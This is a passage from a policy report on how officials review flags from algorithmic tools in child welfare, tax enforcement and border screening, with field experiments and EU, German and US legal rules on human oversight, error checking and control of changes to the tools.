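The county's worry about manipulation had some basis. One participant avoided entering too many allegations when doing so might raise the score unfairly. Records will not show this kind of override, because the worker changes the score instead of disagreeing with it. It also corrupts the data that developers will use to train the next version. Secrecy doesn't seem to have prevented it, and may have encouraged it by leaving staff with no better way to make the tool reflect what they knew.

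### Why staff follow flags they doubt and stop reporting errors

Staff told the researchers that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often staff overrode the highest-risk flags. Nobody knew of an official limit on overrides, but several felt they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. Some admitted agreeing with the tool against their own judgement. One said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool."

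Managers have good reasons to monitor override rates, including the possibility that staff are leaving children at risk. Here, though, the monitoring may have made staff more cautious about disagreeing with the tool. An analyst who saw fewer overrides might then wrongly conclude that the tool had improved. The caution burdened both the families who faced needless investigations and the social workers who carried them out. The social workers complained to supervisors about pointless cases. Because the social workers couldn't see the scores, supervisors found it hard to explain why they had sent those cases.

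Having to explain each override in writing added to the pressure on staff to agree with flags. The developers had intended the explanation to make staff stop and think, but staff found it tedious and weren't sure anyone read it. They could save time by agreeing with a doubtful flag.

The hotline's tool had a field for comments and questions, and staff had used it, whereas a third of the Insight users surveyed at Social Security thought there was no way to give feedback. But hotline staff said they often got no reply, or got one explaining why the score was right. They found some replies dismissive or even hostile, and one staff member said "there's no point" in commenting. Staff also believed they disagreed with the tool less often than before, partly because they had given up on changing it.

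If both overrides and error reports decline over several years, the tool may have improved, or staff may have stopped trying to correct it. The tool's owners could check by counting how many reports they answered and how many led to a change. Some of the reported scores may be correct, and the owners should then say so. But if their reply also shows which records produced the score, the worker can check the explanation and might find a wrong record that the owners missed.

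Staff also had little chance to learn from their own decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that call workers weren't told what happened to the families, whether or not they had recommended an investigation. A worker who overrode a flag never found out if the child was safe, and so couldn't confidently report that the flag had been wrong. The county could regularly send each worker a summary of what investigators found in the cases that worker had referred for investigation. That would still leave out the cases closed without one, and workers might become too cautious if they heard only about the tragedies.

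In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) came to compatible conclusions at a different child-welfare agency, in the US Midwest. Over eight months there, they attended 55 meetings and interviewed 20 people about four tools, used for decisions such as where a foster child should live. They found that a tool can support caseworkers' judgement if the agency's procedures fully back it, but undermines that judgement if it is used mainly to serve those procedures. They also found that staff and managers both have to trust the outcome a tool aims at, whereas the hotline's workers did not.

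In later interviews, researchers showed 12 of the hotline's staff ideas for redesigning the tool. Staff strongly favoured those that would help them understand the score, control it and give feedback. People usually like the idea of more control, so this preference is weak evidence that a redesign would improve staff's decisions. A cheaper first step would be to answer the comments staff already send.

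## What experiments show about officials and flags

The Allegheny hotline's records show how staff responded to the scores they saw, but not what they would have decided without a tool. An experiment can show this by randomly assigning cases or officials to different procedures. If the groups are large enough, a later difference between them is probably due to the procedure. Few experiments of this kind involve real officials making real decisions. One of the first took place in Senegal, where the tax administration let an algorithm choose about half of the firms it planned to audit.

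### Inspectors and an algorithm choose firms to audit

Until 2017, Senegal's tax inspectors chose every firm for audit. They used rules of thumb, such as avoiding firms with low turnover, but no formula. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes how the administration divided the selection between inspectors and an algorithm from 2018. For full audits, in which a team visits the firm, inspectors chose half of the firms and the algorithm chose the other half. For desk audits, done by one inspector from the office, inspectors and the algorithm chose equal shares, and the researchers picked another 10% to 20% of the firms at random. A high score from the algorithm worked as a flag because it put the firm on an inspector's list.

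The algorithm was a formula that inspectors could read. It raised a firm's score if the firm declared less turnover than customs records or government payments suggested, or if its profit margin was unusually low compared with similar firms. The researchers set the weights by judgement, because the administration had digitised few past audit results and so had little data for training a model.

In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) found that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the algorithm chose, and that those audits detected 47% less evasion. The algorithm's audits were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The researchers estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

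The 47% figure differs from the results in other versions of the study. The 2022 paper, which used partial data on outcomes, found no clear difference in the amount of evasion detected. Another version by Bachas and colleagues put the shortfall at 89%. *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) reports that World Bank staff have since confirmed that the team's code produces the 47% figure. A code check can't show that the researchers made the right choices in their analysis. Because the results changed so much between versions, the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

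Inspectors did better partly because they chose bigger firms. In the 2022 paper, the firms they picked declared an average turnover of 463 million CFA francs, compared with 290 million for the algorithm's picks. If two firms hide the same share of their income, the bigger one owes more. Inspectors almost never chose firms that declared less than 16 million francs, whereas the algorithm treated a very low declaration as a warning sign. Programmers could easily adjust an algorithm to favor big firms. But if a better model would have helped only moderately, inspectors probably also knew things about local firms that weren't in the data.

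The early results on data quality support this explanation. Customs records, government payments or similar outside information existed for only about 28% of taxpayers. Without it, the algorithm had only the firm's own tax return to use, and the full audits it chose were about 11 percentage points less likely to end in a demand for tax than those chosen by inspectors. The algorithm's full audits were about 10 points more likely than the inspectors' to end in a demand when outside information was available.

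### Selected firms that nobody audited

The administration planned far more audits than its inspectors carried out. The 2022 paper gives these totals for three years:

| Type of audit | Chosen by | Firms selected | Audits started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Inspectors | 533 | 304 (57%) |
| Full | Algorithm | 451 | 198 (44%) |
| Desk | Inspectors | 1,658 | 396 (24%) |
| Desk | Algorithm | 1,708 | 300 (18%) |

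Inspectors also started almost 2,500 audits that were not in the programme, about two-thirds of all the audits they started. An inspector who doubted a flag could therefore work on something else instead of rejecting it, which had the same effect as an override but without recording a reason or a label.

The missing audits make it impossible to say how precise either method was. About two-thirds of the full audits that inspectors started ended in a demand for tax. If that rate held for both methods, the algorithm's precision could be from 29% (if all the unaudited firms were honest) to 85% (if they were all evading). For the inspectors' choices, the range is 38% to 81%. This is the selective labels problem again, except that here the officials' preferences decided which flags got a label.

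The 47% shortfall could have three causes. The algorithm may have selected firms with less evasion to find, inspectors may have skipped more of its firms, or they may have audited those firms less thoroughly. Skipping alone can produce a sizeable gap. Suppose inspectors and the algorithm each select 100 firms, and every audit finds the same amount. If inspectors audit 60 of their own firms and 43 of the algorithm's, the audits of the algorithm's firms bring in 28% less money.

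In early data on the 2019 programme, inspectors also spent less time on the algorithm's cases, an average of 19 days compared with 41 for the cases they had chosen. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?*, Brockmeyer's later summary of the trial, also notes that the algorithm's audits were faster. That could be an advantage, or it could mean that inspectors made less effort and gave up sooner on firms they had never wanted to audit. Their pay and promotion didn't depend on treating the two lists equally.

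One comparison in the trial avoids this problem, because the spreadsheets labelled both the algorithm's cases and the random ones as "new methods", so inspectors could not tell them apart. Among the desk audits they started, the algorithm's cases were 8 percentage points less likely than the inspectors' own choices to end in a demand for tax, and the random cases were 15 points less likely. The algorithm may have been better than picking firms at random, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

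A future trial could separate the effect of the flags' quality from the effect of inspectors' attitude to them. The administration could give each inspector some firms chosen by colleagues and some by the algorithm, without revealing which were which. The firms chosen by hand would have to come from colleagues, because inspectors would recognise their own choices even without labels.

### A property-tax trial with the opposite result

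Another experiment with the same tax administration found that an algorithm valued buildings much better than officials did. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods in Dakar, with more than 41,600 properties, into two groups. In one group, officials used their own judgement to value buildings for the property tax. In the other, they recorded each building's features, and an algorithm combined these with satellite images to estimate its value.

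Certified assessors independently valued 2,289 of the properties. The algorithm reduced the average gap from the assessors' values by 45% compared with officials' judgement, and a simpler algorithm that used only remotely collected data reduced it by 56%. The simpler algorithm did better because officials had sometimes entered a building's features incorrectly, which made the first algorithm less accurate. Officials kept an advantage among the cheapest fifth of properties, which they were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue.

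Knebelmann and colleagues give two reasons why their result differs from the audit trial's. The officials who choose audits are highly skilled, and nobody knew the true amount of evasion when the researchers designed the audit formula, whereas the property algorithm learned from 4,916 values set by assessors. Both reasons seem right, and the second matters a great deal for flagging tools because experts who check draft decisions can build up reliable labels, as the assessors did, but a fraud team usually can't.

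### A risk score in Colorado child protection

Grimon and Mills tested whether officials decide better when they can see an algorithm's score, whereas the Senegal audit trial compared officials' choices with an algorithm's. Their trial, reported in *Better Together?*, took place in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For only a random half of households, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the county would place a child in foster care within two years. Each household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again.

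Teams didn't have to use the score, but they wrote it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. They investigated about 30% of children whether or not a score was available.

The researchers then looked at hospital records from across the state, starting 30 days after each child entered the trial. The control group had about 17 injury admissions per 100 children, and the group with scores had about 13. That is 21% lower, but the 95% interval runs from about 43% lower to about 2% higher, so the difference is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.068).

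An index combining six kinds of hospital visit gives a slightly stronger result, a reduction of 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). All six kinds became less common, though none of the individual reductions was significant. Grimon and Mills had registered the six measures before the trial but not the method of combining them. The result held up with several other methods, although it was only marginal with one. The trial is good evidence that the tool did no serious harm overall, and reasonable but not conclusive evidence that it protected children.

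Its evidence on equal treatment is weaker. When teams could not see the scores, they were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. That gap disappeared when teams saw the scores, but the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups behind this comparison had as few as 23. The differences in hospital visits between richer and poorer children, and between ethnic groups, also appeared to shrink. The researchers reported these reductions as highly significant in earlier drafts, but they later found an error in how their software ran the test, and the reductions are no longer distinguishable from zero.

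### Why staff did better without following the score

Teams investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at almost the same rate, with or without the tool, so its benefits did not come from sending more investigators to high-scoring children. But teams with the tool chose different children to investigate. When teams had the score, investigators found an injury on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also had fewer of the hospital visits in the index afterwards.

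Grimon and Mills's explanation is that the score summarised a family's history with child-protection services but left out the new allegation, which the team had just heard. Staff could already look up most of the history, but doing so took time and attention. With a summary in front of them, they could concentrate on what had changed. Their notes fit this explanation. Teams with the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and more likely by about the same amount to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Almost all the benefits were in complicated cases, such as those where the team's notes expressed uncertainty.

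A high score could also be a poor reason to investigate again. Within the previous year, the county had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, and many high-scoring children had an open case. The score predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care, but the team had to decide whether another investigation would help, so a team that decided well would often depart from the ranking.

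This account is plausible, but the trial didn't test it directly. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that any number on the screen might have reminded teams to think about family history. The changes in the notes were also small. A trial could test the explanation by giving some teams a short written summary of the history instead of a score.

The researchers estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, teams with the tool did slightly better, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also looked at children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate. In the control group, these children later had far more of the hospital visits in the index than average, but where teams could see the score, such children had only slightly more.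 A rule requiring staff to investigate every top-scoring child would therefore have added little in this county.

Staff in another trial did shift their decisions towards the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services, but changed little for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities grew. As at the Allegheny hotline, though, new reports are a weak measure of danger. In Colorado, for example, hospital visits fell without a clear fall in new reports.

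Both tools appear to have helped, although staff used them in different ways. If the Colorado county had judged its tool by how often staff agreed with the score, it would have concluded that the tool made no difference.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

Neither child-protection trial deliberately showed staff a wrong score, so neither could measure how often staff would catch one. Survey experiments can test deference more directly, because the researchers write the case and the advice. The best-known ones on public decisions are the three Dutch studies in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022), two with citizens and one with civil servants.

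The researchers tested for two patterns. The first was general automation bias. They gave some participants a prediction from an algorithm and others the same prediction from a human expert. If people defer to algorithms in particular, the first group should follow the advice more often. The second was selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. For example, a reviewer might check a flag on one claimant carefully but accept an equally doubtful flag on a claimant from a minority group.

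| Participants | More deference to the algorithm than to the expert? | More deference when advice matched a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | No | Not tested |
| 904 citizens | No | Yes |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In the second study, participants were just as selective with the human expert's advice as with the algorithm's, so the problem was not limited to software. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but civil servants may also differ from other citizens in training, or may have been more careful to give an acceptable answer. The researchers would have to repeat the study in another country, or when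 no such scandal was recent, to find out.

None of the three studies found automation bias, which here means trusting an algorithm more than a person. Participants could still have followed bad advice from both.

Officials elsewhere do apply stereotypes when they judge cases. In the Dakar study, Knebelmann and colleagues showed officials photographs of properties and asked them to estimate the values. Officials valued the same property 31% lower when told that its owner was retired, although retired people's properties were worth no less than others. No algorithm gave advice in that exercise, so it doesn't demonstrate selective adherence, but it does suggest that the Dutch civil servants' result may not apply to officials in general.

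Selective adherence can create unequal treatment even if a tool treats two groups identically. Suppose it wrongly flags 100 people in each group, and reviewers override 60 of those flags in one group and 40 in the other. That leaves 40 people in the first group and 60 in the second wrongly flagged. The overall override rate for false positives, 50%, doesn't show this difference, so an agency would have to compare the groups, using labels from experts who couldn't see whom each case concerned.

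### Experiments on explanations, deadlines and error reports

The Senegal trial also tested whether officials do better when they know why a tool flagged a case. For a random sample of desk audits, the researchers gave inspectors the three main warning signs the algorithm had found. For another sample, inspectors got the firm's data from several sources in one readable spreadsheet. In the 2022 results, which combine the two kinds of help, inspectors were 3.5 percentage points more likely to start an audit when they had the extra information. Once they started, there was no clear change in how likely they were to demand tax. The 95% interval runs from about 6 percentage points less likely to 7 points more likely, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible.

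Examining more flags is useful in itself because it produces more labels. But the explanation was about the firm's tax data, much of which an inspector learns during the audit anyway. An explanation might matter more to a reviewer who has five minutes to decide whether a flag is wrong.

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Cermeno Leon and Ferreira, 2026) reports a trial in Peru that randomly gave some enforcement cases a suggested completion date. This raised the share finished on time by about 4 percentage points. The trial also randomly assigned analysts to receive cases from either a manager or an optimisation algorithm. The algorithm lowered the share finished on time by about 5 percentage points, from 40%, because managers had been matching complex cases to experienced analysts. The algorithm had no effect on fines or appeals.

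This trial concerned who handled a case and how quickly, so it can't show whether a deadline makes a reviewer more likely to accept a wrong flag. Its result on case assignment still matters to agencies that assign flags to reviewers automatically. If a manager knows which reviewer understands four-weekly pay or foreign pensions, an agency that switches to an automatic queue can lose the use of that knowledge, even if the flags don't change.

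The evidence on requiring officials to give reasons for overrides is indirect. In the earlier labelling experiment, extra effort discouraged corrections, but the task didn't involve decisions about anyone's benefits. None of the trials in Senegal, Peru, the US or the Netherlands compared officials who had to justify an override with officials who didn't, and none tested a warning such as "four in ten of these flags are wrong".

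None of these experiments tested a channel for reporting errors, or checked whether a new version of a tool worked better after using reviewers' feedback. The case for error reports therefore rests on reasoning, simulations and examples like those in earlier sections.

Such an experiment would be harder to design than one on scores because an agency's offices usually share one tool. If one office's reports lead to a correction, offices without a report button benefit too. A trial could avoid this problem in two stages. The agency would first give a random half of its offices a report button and a promised reply. It would then compare how many reports from each half experts confirmed as correct, since a button may also attract mistaken complaints. In the second stage, developers would build two new versions of the tool, one using the confirmed reports and one without them, and run both on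 the same new cases. Experts who didn't know which version had raised a flag would label the cases on which the versions disagreed. Those labels, together with the number of flags the two versions had in common, would be enough to show which version had raised more right flags and which had raised more wrong ones.

### What field trials and hypothetical cases can establish

Only a field trial can show whether a tool makes children safer or brings in more tax. Officials in a field trial also have their usual workload, colleagues and managers, which strongly affect how they treat flags. A survey about an imaginary family is unlikely to reproduce the pressure that Allegheny's staff felt to agree with the tool.

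But a field trial tests several things at once. In the Senegal trial, the researchers can't fully separate the effects of the formula, the shortage of data and the inspectors' preference for their own choices. Researchers also often don't know the correct answer in each case, and no responsible agency would deliberately show social workers a false score for a real child. The hotline's software fault produced only 41 wrong flags, but an experiment needs about 350 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share that reviewers catch. If 80% of the tool's flags are correct, that means about 1,750 flags per group.

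With hypothetical cases, researchers can create as many wrong flags as they need and change one detail at a time, such as the claimant's name, so these cases are the better way to detect selective adherence. But participants have nothing at stake and know only what the researchers wrote. The Colorado teams used the allegation, the family's circumstances and one another's knowledge, and a one-page description would have left out most of what made the teams useful.

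Field data and a photograph exercise can also support a conclusion better together than either could alone. In Dakar, officials undervalued expensive properties in the exercise just as they did in the field. They had nothing to gain from a low figure in the exercise, so the researchers concluded that officials in the field mostly lacked knowledge and were not colluding with owners.

Agencies that check documents could combine the methods by adding old decisions that contain known errors to reviewers' normal work and randomly varying the review procedure. Some reviewers would have to explain each override, some would have to explain each acceptance, and some would see the tool's error rate. Reviewers should know that the agency runs such tests, but not which files are tests, because they may take more care with those files.

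## What the law requires of reviewers and of changes to the tool

Laws on flagging tools often require an agency to have a human reviewer but rarely require it to find out how many wrong flags the reviewer catches. An agency can usually comply without ever giving its staff a test file to review.

A lawmaker who wants to protect people from wrong flags can impose three duties: to let a person make the decision, to check the tool for errors, and to control how the tool changes. Fulfilling one doesn't fulfil the others. Telangana let officials override its Samagra Vedika system, so a person made each decision. But the power to override didn't show how often the system linked people to the wrong car, and it didn't limit how the system's owners could change the matching.

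### The EU ruling on air passenger data

In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied all three duties to a flagging system that the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human-rights group, had challenged as an invasion of privacy. Airlines must send passengers' booking data to a passenger information unit in the member state concerned. Before the passengers arrive, the unit's software compares the data with databases of wanted people and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals.

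Individual reviews had shown that at least five out of six people identified by the software in 2018 and 2019 were false positives, so its precision was at most 17%. The Court let the system stand because the software had also identified some passengers who presented a risk. But it held that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification" by people. Careless reviewing would therefore weaken the legal case for the system.

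The unit must "individually review any positive match by non-automated means". It may pass a match to the police or other authorities only if the review leaves a reasonable suspicion, and not if staff have reason to believe the result is discriminatory. In effect, the law requires an upfront check, much like the payroll check that HMRC moved to the end of its process. Member states must give reviewers clear and objective criteria, so that two reviewers treat similar passengers alike. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result.

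Reviewers who reject at least five flags in six are plainly not approving them automatically. But their rejection rate can't show whether they reject the right ones, because it comes from their own findings. The passages on individual review cover only passengers whom the software has flagged. A random audit of unflagged passengers would reveal some false negatives, but staff would have to look into the travel of people with nothing linking them to a crime.

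### What a feedback loop may change

The EU's directive on passenger data requires "pre-determined" criteria. The Court held that this rules out self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights. The Court also reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, a reviewer can't properly check the flag and the passenger can't effectively challenge it in court.

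The same ruling requires units to revise the criteria regularly in the light of experience, "in order to reduce, as much as possible, the number of 'false positives'". They must also update the criteria to reflect changes in terrorism and serious crime, and take account of circumstances that point to innocence as well as guilt. Reviewers' findings must therefore inform changes to the tool, but a person has to make those changes.

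Suppose a unit flags passengers who buy a one-way ticket shortly before departure. In a year the criterion flags 600 people. Reviewers clear 500 of them, including 200 seasonal farm workers. The unit may use software to group the reviewers' reasons and find this pattern. Staff could then add an exonerating circumstance for people who make the same trip every spring, test it on stored cases, and adopt it until the next review. A program that reduced the weight of one-way tickets every night, as reviewers cleared more flags, would break the rule even if it produced fewer false positives.

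A model that developers retrain offline and release only after an official approves it falls between these two cases. The ban concerns systems that change without human intervention or review, so this arrangement may comply with its wording. But if the official approves a thousand new weights without understanding what they do, the Court's concern about unexplained flags still applies. The safest reading is that someone must be able to say what changed and why the tool now flags a given passenger.

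The ban is based on the interpretation of a word in one directive, so it doesn't directly bind a benefits agency. The argument about opacity may apply more widely, because it rests on the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

### Random selection in German tax law

Section 88(5) of Germany's Fiscal Code deals with the false negatives that a review of flags can't reveal. It allows tax authorities to use automated systems to decide which returns need a closer look, and sets four minimum requirements for them. Each produces different information about the system's errors:

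| Requirement | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Officials fully examine a sufficient number of cases chosen at random | False negatives, and how common mistakes are overall |
| Officials examine whatever the system flags | False positives |
| Officials can choose other cases for full examination | False negatives that someone suspects, including new kinds, but not how common they are |
| The authorities regularly review whether the system meets its aims | No new errors, but patterns in the findings from the other three |

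The random cases are essential because an official may never see an unflagged return. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by a German state's audit office, explains that the authorities can issue a tax assessment electronically if the filter finds nothing to check. If the filter flags an item, staff generally deal only with that item. A full examination can therefore also find mistakes elsewhere in a flagged return.

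Random selection is also a standard for judging the filter. The German hackers' association CCC told the federal parliament in 2016 that the system should find more faulty returns than random selection would, without favouring particular groups of people or kinds of mistake. An agency can test this only if it examines the random cases at least as thoroughly as the flagged ones.

The state's tax offices did not do so. The auditors checked 488 randomly selected assessments and found shortcomings in 293, or 60%. These included failures to establish the facts as well as definite mistakes, so the tax was not necessarily wrong in all 293. Officials had taken steps to establish the facts in only about a fifth of the cases. On balance, they had set the tax more than €175,000 too low. The auditors could see no difference in depth between the random checks and the ordinary ones.

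The state carried out over 1.3 million income-tax assessments a year and had a random quota of 2%, which means about 26,000 full examinations. A sample this large gives a precise estimate of the error rate, but the estimate will be too low if officials miss mistakes. For example, if 10% of returns contain a mistake and officials find half of these mistakes, the sample would give an estimate of 5%, with a 95% interval from about 4.7% to 5.3%.

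Working groups of federal and state officials use such results to adjust the filter's rules and cover risks that it misses. According to Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, most of the state's analyses for these groups relied on the random cases, so bad checks in local offices could lead to bad changes nationwide. The analyses also consisted mainly of average increases in tax, without the reasons for the increases, and a working group can't tell from the averages alone which rules to change.

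The state tax office answered that most of the cases predated staff training and that officials were already making more corrections. The auditors still wanted written standards for the checks and a greater role for supervisors, and noted that audit offices in Bavaria and Berlin had reported similar problems. According to ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), the Bavarian audit office's 2022 report found that the system still had defects more than ten years after its introduction. The law guaranteed a random sample but did not ensure that staff had time to examine it properly.

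Section 88(5) also prohibits publishing details of the system if that could endanger uniform and lawful taxation. This is for good reason, since a taxpayer who knew that the filter ignored claims under €500 could claim €499. But taxpayers then depend on auditors to find out whether the system works. The passenger ruling also permits some secrecy, but a court must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake.

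### When a flag counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. An agency might seem to avoid the rule simply by having an official confirm each flag.

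In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. SCHUFA, the German credit agency in the case, had argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. By the same reasoning, a flag could count as the decision if officials nearly always follow it and the consequence is serious. Stopping someone's benefit is probably serious enough, but quietly opening a file probably isn't. An EU agency that suspended payments as HMRC did, with staff who had little to look at beyond the match, would find it hard to argue that a person had really decided.

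Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, quotes European data protection authorities as saying that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Some guidance treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This test is risky because a low override rate can also mean that the tool works well. A regulator would do better to ask how many wrong flags reviewers catch, and whether they have the records, time and authority to catch them.

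### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act will add more detailed duties for tools it classes as high-risk, including tools that public bodies use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The duty to support the "AI literacy" of staff who work with these systems already applies.

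Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse the output". Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That organisation must also monitor the system and pass relevant information to the maker, who must run a monitoring plan for as long as the system is in use. An official's error report could reach the maker this way, but the Act doesn't require that the official have a report button or receive an answer.

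Unlike the passenger ruling, the Act allows systems to keep learning while in use. Article 15 requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into the system's later inputs. A substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the system meets the rules, but changes that the developer planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. A tool that retrained itself within such limits could comply with the Act but still be illegal for screening air passengers.

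Flagging software that only follows rules written by people generally falls outside the Act. A tool may also be exempt if it performs a narrow procedural task, or if it looks for departures from earlier decisions without replacing the human assessment. A program that checks drafts could qualify for one of these two exemptions. A model that scores claimants can't qualify for either if it profiles people, though a lawyer might argue that merely choosing claims for a check isn't an assessment of eligibility.

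### US federal guidance

US agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office, OMB, issued in April 2025. OMB's later memorandum on language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), still refers agencies to M-25-21's requirements. The strictest of these cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Tools that determine continued eligibility for benefits or detect fraud against government services are presumed to be high-impact if their output is such a basis.

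A tool can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an agency can't avoid the duties just by adding a reviewer. It could still argue that an official's own research, rather than the flag, was the principal basis for a decision. It must put such a determination in writing and publish a summary.

For high-impact tools, the memorandum imposes versions of all three duties:

| Purpose | What agencies must do |
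|---|---|
| Human decision | "ensure human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases" |
| Appeal | Give people "access to a timely human review" and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" |
| Finding errors | Test the tool before use, then "conduct testing and periodic human review", "where feasible" |
| Feedback | Let end users and the public comment "where appropriate", and "use such feedback to inform agency decision-making" |
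| Control of changes | Plan how to reassess the tool after a "significant modification" |

The OMB memorandum's feedback duty comes closer than any of the European rules to requiring a channel for error reports, since "end users" would normally include the officials who handle flags. But the agency can decide where feedback is appropriate, and a yearly survey might be enough. The memorandum doesn't require the agency to answer each report or say whether it changed the tool. OMB also requires "training, assessment, and oversight" for the people who operate a tool. An agency could meet that requirement with a short quiz or, far more usefully, by measuring how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

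A "significant modification" is one that makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. Small changes can add up without any of them reaching that standard. If developers retrain a model ten times and each version loses 1% of the previous version's correct flags, 200 correct flags become about 181. An agency can prevent this by comparing each new version with the last fully tested version as well as the previous one.

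The duties don't apply to the intelligence agencies. A pilot is also exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency follows the practices where practicable. The officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but must review the waiver every year. An agency must stop using a high-impact tool that doesn't comply and has no exemption or waiver.

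The definition of AI also leaves out "systems whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". This could exclude much of the software that has harmed people. If SAVE uses only fixed rules, none of these duties cover it. A naturalised citizen who loses a registration because of an old Social Security record suffers the same harm whether or not the software counts as AI. Congress or OMB could close the gap by defining the covered tools by their effect on people.

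The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) has made recommendations that go further in some respects but aren't binding. In 2021 it issued advice on quality assurance for agencies that decide individual cases, and suggested random sampling as one way to choose decisions for review. This advice isn't limited to AI, so an agency could use it to audit decisions made with the help of hand-written rules. In 2024 ACUS advised agencies to consider both the risks and the benefits of algorithms used in regulatory enforcement. An agency like the Social Security Administration could combine the two sets of advice by sampling both flagged and unflagged decisions and sending the results to the people who maintain the tool.

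### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green found that none required agencies to test beforehand how well people worked with the algorithm. The argument against such policies has five steps:

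1. Policies let governments use error-prone algorithms in serious decisions, provided that a person oversees each decision.
2. This protects people only if the overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones.
3. Research shows that people can't do this reliably, even when they have training, explanations and the freedom to disagree.
4. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe without making them safe, so governments adopt algorithms that they should have improved or rejected.
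5. When an algorithm causes harm, agency leaders and vendors can blame the official who accepted its output, although they chose the algorithm and decided how staff would use it.

Most of the evidence is about the third step. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode advice to release defendants, which increased detention. Explanations of an algorithm's output led some people to trust it more even when it was wrong. Green adds that checking a prediction may be harder than making one, especially if the agency bought the algorithm because it predicts better than staff do.

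A case in Detroit illustrates the shift of blame. Police arrested a man after a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong, and the police chief attributed the arrest to "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Even excellent reviewers would struggle with such a tool. The following figures assume that reviewers keep every correct flag and catch either 60% or 95% of the wrong ones:

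| Tool's precision | Precision after reviewers catch 60% of wrong flags | After they catch 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (Detroit) | 9% | 45% |
| 17% (air passengers, at most) | 33% | 80% |
| 40% (the running example) | 63% | 93% |

Even if reviewers caught 95% of the errors made by a tool as poor as Detroit's, over half of the flags they accepted would still be wrong. An agency can't solve that by telling its staff to be more careful. This supports the claim that leaders are responsible for what they ask reviewers to check, even if one doubts that reviewers are generally bad at checking.

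Green also argues that some algorithms may be unjust even when they are accurate, for example because they expand surveillance, and that better reviewers would then make it harder to argue that the government shouldn't use these algorithms at all.

### Replies to Green

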